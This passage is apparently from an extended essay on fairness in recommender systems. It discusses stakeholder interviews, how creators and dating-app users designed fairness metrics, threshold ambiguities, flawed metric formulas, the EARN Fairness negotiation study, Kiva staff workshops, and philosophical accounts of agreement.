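Some users admitted that they had no direct evidence of unfair pricing on this platform and were judging it by their experience of other platforms. A company should respond to this suspicion by checking its prices, publishing what it finds and explaining why it shows new shops. It should not change its ranking because of a mistaken belief. If the suspicion turns out to be correct, the fix is up to whoever sets the prices and may not involve the recommender.

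This study is a useful addition to research in which most participants were American or European. It doesn't show that Chinese users care more about prices than Western users do, because ordering dinner raises different concerns from lending money or listening to music. All the users were also between 20 and 40, although Chen and colleagues say this covers the platform's main age groups.

### What small samples and stated views can support

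A small interview study can miss a concern. Suppose one artist in ten has a particular complaint and would mention it in any interview. Interviews with nine randomly chosen artists would miss it 39% of the time, while interviews with 30 would miss it 4% of the time. Agreement in a small group is weak evidence for the same reason. If a quarter of all artists opposed a policy, all nine artists in a random sample would support it about once in 13 times.

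None of these studies chose people at random, so the real uncertainty is greater. They can also miss whole groups, such as artists who gave up music because listeners couldn't find them. If a company wants to know how many providers share a concern, it can use interviews to write the questions and then survey a representative sample.

People's judgements of fairness also depend on how a system treats them. Ferraro and colleagues cite an online experiment in which participants rated an algorithm as fairer when it favoured them, even when the researchers had described it as very biased against a demographic group. Asking only the people who benefit from a recommender could therefore make it look fairer than it is.

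Participants' limited knowledge of the technology is a problem for only some questions. Artists can tell that an old song tops their profile without understanding the algorithm, but if they say that the system ignores newcomers, they are making a claim about the software, which the company should check. A briefing helps people give informed answers, but it also suggests what to complain about. Researchers can reduce this effect by asking people about their own experiences before the briefing, then asking again afterward.

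Finally, Smith notes that participants may value something in theory without prioritising it in practice, and may not be aware of the difference. A student who says they would accept less personalised recommendations to help poor borrowers might still choose the borrower with the most appealing photograph. Holm and Sørensen collected donated listening histories as well as interviews, which could be used to compare what people say with what they do, but their summary doesn't report such a comparison.

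Even so, people's behaviour may not show what they think is fair. The student who wanted fairness switched on by default expected to make biased choices and wanted help noticing them. A company that looked only at the student's clicks would see the biased choices but not the wish to correct them. Behaviour is the better evidence of whether lenders will keep lending after a change to the ranking, but what they say after time to think may be the better evidence of which goal they would endorse.

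## Turning a concern into a definition, a metric and a threshold

Interviews can establish that a video maker feels overlooked or that a dating-app user feels unsafe, but engineers need something measurable to test a new release against. Someone has to decide which records would show the problem, how to combine them into a number, and which values are acceptable. Social scientists have the same difficulty measuring qualities such as intelligence and trust, and fairness researchers have borrowed their methods.

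### Checking that a number measures fairness

A *construct* is a quality that nobody can observe directly, such as intelligence or fairness. To measure one, researchers choose a *proxy*, which is something they can observe and expect to vary with the construct. An exam mark is a proxy for what a student has learned. *Construct validity* is how well the metric measures what people say it measures. A metric also needs *reliability*, meaning that similar inputs give similar results, but a reliable metric can still measure the wrong thing.

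Abigail Jacobs and Hanna Wallach applied this framework to algorithmic fairness in *Measurement and Fairness* (2021), and Smith adapts it into six tests. The table applies the tests to an invented news service that compares how long older and younger readers spend on recommended articles and treats equal times as equal satisfaction.

| Test | Question | Answer for reading time |
|---|---|---|
| Face validity | Does the metric look reasonable? | Yes, because people tend to leave articles that bore them |
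| Content validity | Does it cover the whole concern? | No, because a reader can spend ten minutes on an article and regret it |
| Convergent validity | Does it agree with related measures? | The service could compare it with readers' ratings |
| Discriminant validity | Does it also pick up something unrelated? | Yes, reading speed |
| Predictive validity | Does it predict what it should? | The service could check whether readers with longer times renew their subscriptions |
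| Consequential validity | What happens when people act on it? | Editors may commission longer articles |

Jonathan Stray and colleagues, whom Smith quotes, raised the problem with reading speed. If older users read more slowly, the time they spend overstates their satisfaction. Suppose older readers need 25% longer than younger readers for the same text. If both groups spend equal time on an article, the older group reads 20% less of it, but the metric shows no difference.

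One expert Smith interviewed described a quicker check. A team writes down in plain English what a rise or fall in the metric would mean to a particular stakeholder, then looks for ways to move the metric without advancing the goal. The news service would soon notice that it could increase the time older readers spend reading by sending them longer articles.

Face validity depends on who judges the metric. An engineer may find a metric reasonable even though the people it describes would immediately reject it, so it makes sense to ask those people.

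### Thirteen providers design their own metrics

In the focus groups where Smith left fairness undefined, participants went on to design their own metrics (Smith, Satwani and colleagues, 2024, *Recommend Me?*). Six content creators, who posted on services such as Instagram and TikTok, and seven dating-app users met online in four groups. Each 90-minute session had four activities. Participants first described their experience of the recommender, then recalled times when it had treated them fairly or unfairly. Next, each group picked a platform that all its members knew, and everyone wrote fairness goals and a short definition for it. Finally, each participant designed a metric, specifying the data it needed, the groups to compare and the result that would count as fair enough.

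The creators mostly complained about getting too little exposure. One thought big accounts went viral with the same kind of content that small accounts posted. Another gained one or two followers a day, while people doing similar work had tens of thousands of followers.

The dating-app users were more worried about exposure to the wrong people. Two had told their apps that they weren't interested in men and still received likes from men. Another got a racist message from someone outside his stated preferences. Doubling the number of strangers who saw these users' profiles would improve an app's results on many exposure metrics but make the users' experience worse.

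Both kinds of provider also wanted transparency, such as an explanation when a platform removes a post. Smith and colleagues point out that transparency lets people check that a system does what they expect, but isn't a claim about how the system distributes benefits. A platform should track transparency separately, because a better explanation can't make up for lost exposure. One dating-app user said that knowing more about how an app worked would make it seem fairer even if it wasn't.

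Most participants were white women, and many didn't know how the algorithms worked. The session plan gave them about ten minutes to write a metric before discussing it, so the metrics are first drafts. Two of them show how much work it takes to turn a good idea into a usable formula.

### A creator's wish for equal exposure

A creator who posts movement videos to more than 10,000 followers wrote down "exposure consistency" as a goal and defined fairness as equal opportunity for all users. Her metric compared the average "exposure percentage" of creators from different demographic groups, and she would consider the platform fair if the averages were "within 5% of each other".

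She didn't specify what the percentage was a percentage of. Another creator's metric suggests one answer, the share of an account's followers who see a post:

exposure rate = followers who see the post ÷ all followers

gap = highest group average − lowest group average

Dividing exposure by follower count makes accounts of different sizes easier to compare. But it leaves out people who don't follow the account yet, and they matter most to the creator gaining one or two followers a day. An account whose 200 followers see everything it posts has a perfect rate but may never grow. The creator who suggested measuring exposure among followers also thought the measure might work less well for large accounts.

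The formula also needs a rule for removed posts. The creator with the movement videos said that a platform had removed content as too sexual even though it showed her dancing fully clothed. If the platform averages only the posts still online, removing a post that hardly anyone saw raises her group's average. Counting removed posts as zero would fix this, provided that the platform excludes posts it had good reason to remove. Somebody would have to review those decisions, because the exposure data don't show whether a removal was justified.

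Two other creators wanted exposure to depend on the quality of the content, regardless of the creator's race or gender. Under that definition, a gap in exposure between groups is evidence of unfairness only if their posts are equally good on average. Smith and colleagues describe measuring quality as an open problem, and the creators disagreed about what deserved exposure. One of the two made art with AI. An illustrator in the same group regarded AI-generated art as theft from artists she knew and wanted platforms to ban it, but he thought a ban would be unfair to him. The platform has to decide whether to include his posts in the comparison before it computes the gap.

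### A dating profile shown to the wrong people

One of the women who received likes from men said that these likes wasted the men's time as well as hers, since she would reject any man. She defined fairness as equal visibility for all profiles within the groups where their owners want to appear. Her metric, the *categorical rejection rate*, would count how many "categorically incompatible profiles" the app shows to a user.

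That metric measures the reverse of her complaint. She objected to the people who saw her profile, but the metric counts the profiles that she sees. The two rates are:

rate in her feed = excluded people in her feed ÷ everyone in her feed

rate for her profile = views of her profile by excluded people ÷ all views of her profile

Suppose the app shows her 200 women and no men, while her own profile gets 400 views, 100 of them from men. Men make up 0% of the profiles she sees but 25% of the views she gets. An app that applied her filter only to her own feed would get a perfect score on the metric she wrote, and men would keep liking her profile. This mistake is easy to make and overlook because both rates seem to be about mismatched profiles. Working through an example like this with her would probably have revealed it.

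The corrected rate still covers only part of her definition. The app could reduce the rate to zero by showing her profile to five women and nobody else, so her definition also needs a metric for how much of her intended audience sees her. Another participant proposed that an app is fair if it shows a profile to at least 50–60% of the intended users. In a city with 10,000 women looking for women, the app would have to show her profile to at least 5,000 of them. He may instead have meant that 50–60% of the people who see a profile should belong to its intended audience. The app in the example would pass that test with 75%, even though a quarter of the views come from men.

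The app also needs data on who belongs to an excluded group. A nonbinary participant suspected that apps sorted people as men or women by their appearance. If the app calculates the rate from inferred gender, any misclassified profile will look correctly matched. Self-declared gender is a better basis, although some users will leave it blank.

The woman wanted her metric to focus on marginalised users, such as LGBTQ+ people. Setting a maximum rate of being shown to excluded people for every group fits her concern better than requiring equal rates between groups, because being shown to them is unwelcome whatever happens to others. If the metric compared marginalised users' average rate with everyone else's and both were 25%, the gap would be zero but her complaint would remain.

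A platform may not want to honour every exclusion. Smith and colleagues cite research arguing that dating apps may sometimes have a duty to override stated preferences, because these can reflect and amplify discrimination in society. Some participants wanted apps to show people a wider variety of profiles but feared this would expose users to abuse. One mentioned trans people whom apps had matched with transphobic users. The formula would treat a woman's exclusion of men and a user's exclusion of an ethnic group equally, so the app has to decide beforehand which exclusions it will protect.

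### What "within 5%" means

The creator's 5% threshold could mean percentage points or a relative difference. Suppose posts by one group of creators reach an average of 12% of their followers, and posts by another group reach 16%. The gap is 4 percentage points, so the platform passes if the threshold is in percentage points. But 12 is 25% less than 16, so the platform fails badly if the threshold is relative. The table shows the same 4-point gap at three levels of exposure.

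| Group averages | Difference in points | Relative difference | Within 5 points? | Within 5% of the higher average? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% and 5% | 4 | 80% | Yes | No |
| 12% and 16% | 4 | 25% | Yes | No |
| 76% and 80% | 4 | 5% | Yes | Yes |

The percentage-point test is very lenient when exposure is low. A platform can't fail it if no group's average is above 5%, so a platform could pass by showing everyone's posts to fewer people. The relative test avoids this and fits equal opportunity better, since a creator in the first row gets a fifth of the exposure of a creator in the other group.

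The relative test is unreliable for small groups. Suppose a platform treats two groups identically, both have a true average of 16%, and individual creators' rates have a standard deviation of 10 percentage points. With 100 creators in each group, the measured averages would differ by more than 5% over half the time by chance alone. With 10,000 in each group, this would almost never happen. The platform therefore needs to define "5%" and also set either a minimum group size or a margin for chance.

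It is also unclear how much the creator cared about this particular number. The creators' worksheet, reproduced in Smith's dissertation, included an example metric under which a platform was fair if no race got over 10% more exposure than the others. Participants could consult the worksheet as they wrote, so it may have suggested the form and rough size of her threshold. The example has the same ambiguity. Two of the dating-app users said thresholds were hard to choose, and one called such cut-offs arbitrary.

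People may find it easier to judge a familiar case than a percentage. A platform could tell creators that one group earns $300 a month while another with the same number of followers earns $400, then ask whether that gap is acceptable and, if not, what gap would be. Creators would still give different answers.

An expert in Smith's study proposed a threshold based on what users notice. They might not notice an unfairness score changing from 0.05 to 0.08, but they would probably notice a change to 0.25. This is a sensible standard for recommendation quality, which people experience directly. It works less well for creators because they can't see how much exposure others get, and a loss too small to notice in a week can add up over a year.

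Three of the experts said they set no fairness threshold. They made the system as fair as they could while keeping its business performance above a fixed minimum, an approach similar to an accuracy budget. Because only business performance has a fixed limit, a gap between 12% and 16% can persist without anyone having judged it acceptable.

A team should record its choice in enough detail for someone else to repeat the calculation. One practitioner in *Fairness-in-the-Workflow* thought documentation was a good idea but wasn't sure how specific to be. For the creator's metric, the team should at least record who counts as a follower, how removed posts enter the average, how the platform assigns people to groups, and whether "5%" is relative.

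### Choosing a published metric at Spotify

Most companies would rather choose an existing metric than invent one. Smith and Beattie (2022), in *RecSys Fairness Metrics*, note that researchers have introduced dozens of metrics, many with their own settings and thresholds, and that a team in a hurry may feel it should "just choose one". An earlier decision tree for choosing fairness metrics was designed for yes-or-no classification rather than ranking. Its questions, such as whether an intervention was punitive or assistive, also required users to know the language of policy and ethics.

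*Scoping fairness objectives and identifying fairness metrics for recommender systems* (Smith, Beattie and Cramer, 2023) presents a similar aid for recommenders, a tree of questions that leads to a category of metrics. The researchers collected 42 papers and kept the 24 that introduced a new metric and made assumptions realistic enough for a large service. Fourteen of these covered providers, nine covered consumers and one covered both. The researchers then held 15 interviews with Spotify staff, including machine learning engineers, data scientists and product managers. Before the interview, participants chose a recommender they knew and described a harm it might cause. They then worked through the tree, which the researchers revised five times over the course of the interviews.

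The provider side of the final tree asks up to five questions. The table answers them for the creator who wanted equal exposure.

| Question | Answer |
|---|---|
| Might the system be unfair to people who create items or people who receive them? | People who create them |
| Is the concern about individuals or groups? | Groups |
| Should the metric examine one group or compare several? | Compare several |
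| Are items missing from the lists, or too low in them? | Missing |
| Should exposure be equal, or match relevance? | Equal |

These answers lead to a category called "multi-group item exposure". The dating-app user's complaint doesn't lead to any category, because the tree has no question about whether the people who see an item are the ones its provider wanted to reach. The options based on relevance could make things worse for her. Relevance in recommenders is usually based on the viewer's preferences, so a man's like would count as evidence that her profile is relevant to similar men. A tree built from published metrics can only lead to things that researchers have already measured, so it makes sense to ask providers about their concerns before using it.

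The Spotify staff had trouble before they reached the technical questions. One called the word "fairly" "legalese" and wanted a concrete definition, while another wanted one based on market research and the company's values. A participant worried about country stereotypes couldn't tell whether to measure fairness to the listeners who would receive stereotyped recommendations or to the artists being stereotyped. The decision tree allowed only one of these choices, though both were reasonable.

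Participants who found a decision easy did not always understand it. Four said the choice between group and individual fairness was one of the easiest, but all four picked the option that fitted their own problem less well. One of them chose individual fairness despite wanting to compare creators from different countries, which is a question about groups. Four found the choice between missing items and low-ranked items the hardest, some because they didn't know the technical terms. Another participant took the path that mentioned "utility" because the company already used that word for its business goals, which would make it easier to persuade a product manager.

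The staff also had no one to make these decisions with. They thought product managers should settle the broad questions, such as which stakeholders to put first, and engineers should settle the technical ones. One participant had found that, at a previous employer, the individual engineers who wrote the code ended up making these decisions.

Smith and colleagues conclude that several metrics may suit a problem equally well, and that practitioners need help weighing the consequences of each. This is consistent with the interviews, but all of them took place at one company, and the study didn't test whether using the tree led people to choose better metrics. The tree may be most useful for showing a team which decisions it hasn't made. For example, someone who can't say whether the concern is about artists or listeners needs to revisit the goal rather than consider more metrics.

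### How a sensible metric can misbehave

Even a metric that suits the goal can give misleading scores because of how it is calculated. Rampisela examined more than 29 fairness measures for recommender systems and found flaws in their formulas and in how they behaved on data.

One common flaw in fairness metrics is that a system can't reach the end of the scale. On the Gini index of exposure, for example, 0 means perfect equality. A small platform with 1,000 posts that shows ten to each of its 50 users has only 500 places to fill, so at least 500 posts appear in nobody's list. If every place counts equally, the fairest possible result gives 500 posts one place each, for an index of 0.5. The least fair result shows everyone the same ten posts, for an index of 0.99. A threshold of 0.3 would be impossible to meet, and a team that measured 0.6 might not realise how close it was to the best achievable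 score.

Rampisela corrects several measures by rescaling them so that the fairest achievable result scores 0 and the least fair scores 1. On that scale, 0.6 becomes (0.6 − 0.5) ÷ (0.99 − 0.5), or about 0.2. The rescaled score is more useful for judging the algorithm, but it doesn't show that at least half the posts got no exposure. Their creators might reasonably ask for longer lists, so the platform should report both scores.

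A measure's scores can also bunch together in one part of its range. Rampisela describes two measures that both run from 0 (fairest) to 1. For the same set of recommenders, one gave scores between 0 and 0.04, and the other between 0.6 and 1. A threshold of 0.05 would pass every system on the first measure and fail every system on the second. A third measure ignores how often the system recommends each item. With 100 songs and 10,000 recommendations, it gives the same score whether every song is recommended 100 times or one song is recommended 9,901 times and the others once each.

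Some measures leave out part of the definition they are supposed to represent. Rampisela found only one existing measure of individual fairness for users that accounted for how similar the users were. That measure compared the items people received but ignored how well the items suited them, so it would register no unfairness if two similar users got identical lists that only one of them liked. Rampisela's alternative takes each pair of users, multiplies the difference in their recommendation quality by how similar they are, and averages the results, so a given difference counts more when the users are more similar. The platform still has to decide what makes two users similar.

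### Whether measuring fairness displaces it

Some focus group participants who designed metrics doubted that platforms should rely on them. The woman who proposed the categorical rejection rate feared that developers would treat a metric as the final step and, as long as the number stayed acceptable, stop spending money to address experiences of unfairness that are harder to count. Smith and colleagues connect this to Goodhart's law, the principle that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target.

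Another participant thought that a platform could meet its threshold by driving away the people the metric was meant to protect. Suppose a dating app has 1,000 LGBTQ+ users. For 600 of them, 40% of profile views come from people they have excluded, and for the other 400 the figure is 5%, so the average is 26%. If the 600 give up and leave, the average falls to 5%, even though the app hasn't changed. This can happen without anyone planning it, because the worst-treated users are the most likely to leave.

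Measurement is still worth doing despite these objections, because people often can't detect unfairness from their own experience. Two of the dating-app users said it was hard to tell whether an app treated them fairly without knowing how it worked. A creator whose post reaches 12% of followers can't know that another group averages 16%. A company that relied on complaints alone would also hear most from people who complain readily.

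The objections do justify collecting other evidence alongside the number and giving it some weight. The dating app could count how many users in each group leave and interview some of those who do. It could also ask current users to describe recent unwelcome contacts, then check whether the metric counted them. If the rate has fallen to 5% and women still report frequent likes from men, the app may be misclassifying people, or a few users may be getting most of the unwanted views.

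Qualitative evidence has weaknesses too. It is slow and expensive to collect, and one expert warned that a single person's bad experience may be a one-off. Another said that anecdotes can be extremely helpful in persuading executives to act, so a vivid story can also draw attention away from a more common problem. A metric is better for judging how widespread a problem is, while interviews are better for checking whether the metric still reflects what people complained about. This check is only useful if the team is willing to change a metric that the system currently passes.

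## Reaching a decision when stakeholders disagree

A precise metric often reveals a disagreement. When someone proposes a formula, two managers who both favour "fair exposure" may discover that one wanted equal shares and the other wanted to reward quality. They might argue until one changes their mind, find a measure they both accept for their own reasons, trade concessions, or let somebody else decide. People call all four outcomes "agreement", but the losing side has a different reason to accept each one, and each breaks down under different conditions.

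### Four outcomes that people call agreement

Suppose a music service is considering a rule that one in ten recommended songs must come from local artists. The table shows four ways artists, listeners and record companies could all come to accept it.

| Outcome | How it might come about | What could undo it |
|---|---|---|
| Consensus on reasons | Everyone is convinced that the service has unfairly overlooked local artists | Evidence that it hasn't |
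| Agreement on a measure for different reasons | Artists want income, listeners want variety, and record companies want to discover new acts | A change that serves one of these aims but not the others |
| Bargain | Record companies dislike the rule but accept it in return for cheaper advertising | A shift in bargaining power |
| Acceptance of a procedure | Artists wanted 20% and record companies 5%, but both had promised to follow a panel's decision | Evidence that the panel was biased |

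Consensus on reasons is the most stable kind because nobody is waiting to reopen the question, but it is also the hardest to reach. People who understand each other can still disagree about which parts of fairness matter most, so a company that waits for a shared theory of fairness may never choose a rule.

In *The Idea of an Overlapping Consensus*, the philosopher John Rawls (1987) asked how citizens with incompatible religions and philosophies could support the same principles of justice, each for their own moral reasons. One person might accept religious toleration because their faith teaches it, and another because they value individual freedom. Both think toleration is right, so neither would abandon it if their own side became dominant.

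Rawls contrasted this with a *modus vivendi*, which is like a treaty that each state keeps only while doing so is in its interest. In the sixteenth century, Catholics and Protestants both thought rulers should suppress heresy, so any tolerance between them existed because neither side could win. A music service could check whether the rule is only a modus vivendi by asking whether the record companies would still keep it if they no longer needed anything from the artists.

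The legal scholar Cass Sunstein described a similar kind of agreement that starts from cases instead of principles. In an *incompletely theorized agreement*, people accept a result and a modest explanation for it without agreeing on a theory. *Political Conflict and Legal Agreement* (Sunstein, 1994) gives the example of people who all want to protect endangered species, some because they feel an obligation to nature, others because they worry about ecological stability, and others because they hope for new medicines.

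Kiva's staff could probably agree on many particular cases without agreeing on a principle. Suppose a loan is $25 short of its target with one day left, and under its contract the borrower gets nothing unless the target is met. An employee who cares most about need and one who cares most about lenders' satisfaction could both want the site to show that loan first, even though they might never agree on what "equal opportunity" means. Sunstein (1995), in *Incompletely Theorized Agreements*, observes that when lawyers disagree about an abstraction, they move to something more particular. A facilitator can do the same by showing two actual listings to people who can't agree on what "merit" means.

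These agreements also help the losers, who in Sunstein's words "lose a decision, but not the world", because nobody has declared their whole view of fairness mistaken. The losers can make the same argument about the next case.

The disadvantage appears when the measure has to change. If listeners skip most of the local songs, those who wanted variety may want to scrap the rule, while artists who wanted income may ask for better positions. The original agreement doesn't settle this, because the parties never agreed on what the rule was for. The parties also need to agree on the evidence. Rawls thought an agreement on principles was worthless without shared rules for deciding whether an institution satisfies them. For the music service, that means deciding which artists count as local and which records to use as evidence.

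Stakeholders who disagree about goals may be able to agree on following past practice. Sunstein describes how the seven members of the US Sentencing Commission could not agree whether punishments should reflect what offenders deserve or deter crime, so they based their guidelines mainly on typical past sentences. Sunstein calls this a reasonable way to reach agreement but admits that the old sentences may have reflected ignorance or prejudice. A marketplace that adopted last year's exposure shares as its target would have the same problem, and its new sellers would stay at 10% of exposure.

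Moving to equal weights can cost one stakeholder more than it benefits another. *A Unifying Human-Centered AI Fairness Framework* (2025) describes a health-data scenario in which healthcare providers care about fairness between individuals and public health officials care about fairness between groups. Changing the weights from 90% and 10% in the providers' favour to equal weights lowered the individual fairness score from 0.87 to 0.81 and raised the group fairness score from 0.92 to 0.93. The paper presents such trade-offs as mild, and both scores stayed high. But the individual score fell by 0.06 while the group score rose by only 0.01, so negotiators should compare the resulting scores as well as the weights.

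### EARN Fairness

Researchers have rarely watched people negotiate over fairness metrics. Luo, Nakao and colleagues (2024) did so in *EARN Fairness* (Explain, Ask, Review and Negotiate), with 18 people who had no background in AI. The study used a simple model, trained on a public set of 1,000 German credit records, that rated applicants' credit as good or bad and was right 76% of the time. Participants took the role of people whom such a model might judge.

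*Explain* and *Ask* took place in individual one-hour sessions. Each participant used an interactive tool that explained eight metrics with charts and let them see the applicants behind each number. They could also change a rating they thought was wrong and see how this affected the metrics. They then ranked their three favourite metrics, set thresholds and gave reasons.

The researchers next formed three teams of six, separating people with similar preferences so that every team would have something to negotiate. One person didn't attend, which left 17. In the *Review* step, each team went over the definitions together. In the *Negotiate* step, the team had to choose or design a metric that every member approved. The researchers stayed out of the discussion but had a voting method ready in case a team couldn't agree.

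Three metrics received most of the first choices in the individual sessions. The table explains each one and gives its closest equivalent for a lending site.

| Metric | Question about credit | Closest question for a lending site |
|---|---|---|
| Conditional statistical parity | Among applicants with the same type of job, do women and men get a good rating equally often? | Among loans of the same type, do women's and men's loans get equal exposure? |
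| Counterfactual fairness | Would this applicant get the same rating if only their gender were different? | Would this loan keep its position if only the borrower's gender were different? |
| Consistency | Do the five most similar applicants get the same rating? | Do similar loans get similar exposure? |

Seven people ranked conditional statistical parity first, six chose counterfactual fairness and five chose consistency. These counts include two people who ranked counterfactual fairness and consistency equally. Nobody ranked demographic parity first, though the researchers describe it as the most widely used metric in fairness research. It compares whole groups without conditions.

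The thresholds varied even more. The largest gap between groups that participants would accept ranged from 0 to 30 percentage points and averaged about 9. Luo and colleagues write that no two participants set the same thresholds for all three categories of metric, though their table shows one pair who did.

### How the three teams settled

The first team narrowed its options by majority vote. It decided to compare groups defined by combinations of traits, such as young women, instead of one trait at a time, and dropped the least popular metrics. That left three members supporting conditional statistical parity and three supporting counterfactual fairness. After discussing their reasons, they agreed to use conditional statistical parity first, then check counterfactual fairness if an applicant complained.

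In the second team, each member presented their favourite metrics in turn, but nobody changed their mind. A vote also failed because they would accept only a unanimous result. They finally combined conditional statistical parity with both individual metrics.

Two members dominated the third team's debate. One wanted to compare people with similar qualifications, and the other wanted to make sure first that age, gender and foreign-worker status had no influence. The team sided with the second member and ranked counterfactual fairness first and conditional statistical parity second.

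All three teams therefore reached a decision without help, which is encouraging. Discussion helped some people understand the metrics better, and one member of the first team saw more clearly why consistency would be hard to explain, but there is less evidence that anyone's preferences changed. Luo and colleagues don't report a second individual ranking after the negotiation, so we can't tell who was persuaded and who only accepted a compromise. The instruction to reach unanimity also encouraged people to combine metrics.

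Combining metrics can postpone a conflict instead of resolving it. A member of the first team pointed out that if 50% of men and 30% of women had good credit, closing the gap in approval rates could mean approving a woman and refusing a man with the same income. If the man complained, his refusal would fail the team's second check, but approving him could reopen the gap. The team's rule doesn't specify which check takes priority.

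A team may also give up less in a compromise than it seems to. One participant noticed that changing an applicant's age or gender hardly affected the model's predictions, although there was a visible difference between age groups. A model like that can easily pass a counterfactual test, so supporters of group fairness give up very little by adding one. Another participant noted that age influences employment and credit history, so comparing only people with similar jobs could hide some of the age-related disadvantage.

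The teams had to choose metrics but did not have to set a shared threshold. Two people could endorse the same metric even if one would tolerate a gap of 30 points and the other would tolerate none, and they might then disagree about whether the model passed.

### From credit ratings to recommendations

Everyone in the EARN study imagined being a person whose credit a model rates, so participants disagreed about principles but their interests did not conflict. On a lending site, a negotiation would include lenders who want their money back and borrowers who want their loan requests to be seen. Luo and colleagues list the absence of other stakeholders, such as policymakers and domain experts, as a limitation of their study, and it is probably the most important one for recommenders.

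Similar loans have to take turns at the top of a list, so consistency would have to apply to exposure over a period that the stakeholders would have to choose.

The credit records included an expert's rating for each applicant, which some of the eight metrics use as the correct answer. A recommender usually has only a relevance score estimated from clicks. If borrowers distrust that score, they will have little reason to accept a metric that depends on it.

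The counterfactual test would also need a different design. Changing one entry from "woman" to "man" is easy in a credit record, but on Kiva the borrower's photograph and story usually reveal their gender, and lenders respond to both. A system could pass a test that changes only the gender entry and still rank women and men differently because of how lenders reacted to their photographs.

Participants would find it harder to learn from examples of recommendations than from examples of credit decisions, because they can judge a credit decision by looking at one applicant, while unequal exposure appears only over many lists. A tool for borrowers might show how often a particular loan would appear during a simulated month, and to whom.

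Stakeholders would also have more to negotiate. Luo, Nakao and colleagues (2025), in *I think this is fair*, asked 26 people to choose which features to protect, as well as the metrics and thresholds. The participants chose many features beyond those the law protects, used different metrics for different features, and sometimes wanted to design their own metrics. A group that had to agree on all this for both consumers and providers could easily run out of time.

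The order of the four steps should also work well in other settings. When people write down their preferences and reasons before they meet, a confident speaker can't determine everyone's starting point. The organisers can also compare the group's decision with the original rankings to see whose concerns it left out.

### What nine Kiva employees could agree on

Robledo Yamamoto and colleagues studied a similar problem inside a working organisation. Between December 2024 and June 2025, they ran three online workshops with nine Kiva employees from five departments. Each workshop had two to four participants and two one-hour sessions. The first session covered search results for a new lender, whose tastes Kiva doesn't know yet, and the second covered personalised emails to existing lenders. In both, participants listed what mattered for fairness, picked the three most important factors, weighed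 them, and predicted how each would affect lenders, borrowers and lending partners.

The researchers found that the themes in the transcripts fitted *organisational justice*, a theory from research on how employers treat employees. It has three parts. Interactional justice concerns whether people receive respect and clear information, procedural justice concerns how decisions are made, and distributive justice concerns who gets what.

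The interactional concerns were mostly about how Kiva presents borrowers. As in the earlier Kiva interviews, one participant worried that a smiling photograph gives a borrower an unfair advantage. Another said Kiva had shortened its loan pages because lenders found them overwhelming. Many lenders never open the full version, so they may not learn that a loan comes with health insurance or training in farming. Two loans could have equal exposure and still differ in these ways.

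The main procedural question was how far Kiva should steer lenders. One participant asked "How much do we want to play God" by telling people what is fair, instead of giving them filters and letting them choose. Letting lenders choose respects their autonomy, but the borrowers they overlook would stay overlooked. Personalisation complicates the choice because it can keep lenders in their old habits even though nobody at Kiva intends that. One suggestion was to ask lenders when they arrive whether they want Kiva to choose loans for them or want to search for themselves. This would make the process more open, but Kiva would still have to decide how to order the loans for lenders who wanted its help.

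Participants struggled to say which outcomes to compare when judging distributive justice. If a lender funds a loan that the borrower never repays, the borrower has benefited but the lender may feel cheated. Another participant recalled lenders who lost money without understanding the risk, and was unsure whether that was a fairness issue.

Each workshop chose three indicators. The most popular were lender conversion, which one participant connected with people returning to lend, and the funding rates of loans that were about to expire or nearly funded. But the groups could not combine their indicators into an overall judgement of whether the system was fair. The factors affect each other, and nobody could predict how improving one would change the rest. One participant proposed choosing weights, trying them out and adjusting them.

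Lender conversion is an example of a metric that stakeholders can support for different reasons. Staff who work with lenders can read it as a sign of satisfaction, and staff who care about borrowers can see it as more money for future loans. But it is weak evidence of fairness, because Kiva could raise conversion by showing lenders more of the loans they already like while loans from unpopular regions waited longer.

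The participants had worked at or with Kiva for 5.5 years on average and knew its trade-offs well, but no lenders, borrowers or lending partners took part. The researchers say they had no access to lenders' details for privacy reasons, and that involving borrowers around the world raised problems of logistics, language and ethics. These obstacles are serious, but the workshops can still show only what staff with different responsibilities could agree on.

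### Indicators as boundary objects

Robledo Yamamoto and colleagues propose that Kiva use the indicators as *boundary objects*, which are flexible enough for each group to use in its own way but stable enough for all groups to recognise as the same thing. The term comes from *Institutional Ecology, 'Translations' and Boundary Objects* (Star and Griesemer, 1989), a history of the Museum of Vertebrate Zoology in Berkeley, California. The museum relied on scientists, amateur collectors, administrators and a wealthy patron, who wanted different things from it. Star and Griesemer argue that these people could work together without consensus because they shared objects such as animal species and the terrain of California.

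At Kiva, employees looking at the same indicator for photographs could learn things from each other that the figures don't contain. An employee who deals with borrowers might point out that some of them find it difficult to take a good picture, while a colleague who deals with lenders might know which pictures attract money. The researchers plan a dashboard to support such conversations. They want it to help employees understand each other and choose a next step, but don't expect complete agreement.

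This suits an organisation whose staff will keep working together, and it avoids a false consensus. But the museum also had strict common methods. Its first director, Joseph Grinnell, gave collectors detailed instructions for recording specimens, and Star and Griesemer credit the museum's success to both these standards and the boundary objects. Kiva would similarly need one definition of "nearly funded", because if one department means 80% and another means 95%, they will be discussing different loans.

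Even with a dashboard, someone needs the authority to choose a ranking, because Kiva's site has to put some loan first whatever its employees think of the indicators. Star and Griesemer acknowledge that their account has a managerial bias, because it describes the director and the patron more fully than the amateur collectors. A dashboard that employees design for employees could have a similar bias against borrowers.

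Stakeholders can keep disagreements visible by recording them with the decision. *Pluralistic-Alignment Urbanism* (2026), a study of how people judge public spaces, collected individual ratings and then held small-group discussions, which sometimes led people to reinterpret a criterion or revise a rating. The organisers recorded the reasons and the remaining disagreement, and used them to classify each criterion as suitable for measurement, contested, or out of scope. Kiva could mark the funding rate of expiring loans as agreed and "impact" as contested, and avoid automatic changes that depend on impact.

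### Whether agreement makes a goal right

Even if all the stakeholders agreed on a fairness goal, they could be wrong. Whether their agreement would still justify the goal depends partly on whether there is a better standard than agreement.

Proceduralists think that a fair process can justify a decision about which reasonable people disagree. Rawls developed this idea for governments. In *The Idea of Public Reason Revisited*, Rawls (1997) holds that people who exercise political power owe others reasons that those others could reasonably accept as free and equal citizens, without being dominated or manipulated. He distinguishes accepting a reason from understanding it with the example of Michael Servetus, who could understand John Calvin's reasons for wanting to burn him at the stake but could not reasonably accept them. A musician can likewise understand that a ranking maximises advertising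 revenue without thinking that this justifies her place in it.

If officials and citizens meet this standard, Rawls thinks a majority's decision binds even those who preferred another. This is the moral basis for accepting a procedure. The losers don't have to believe that 10% is the best share for local artists, only that the process treated them as equals and the result is reasonable.

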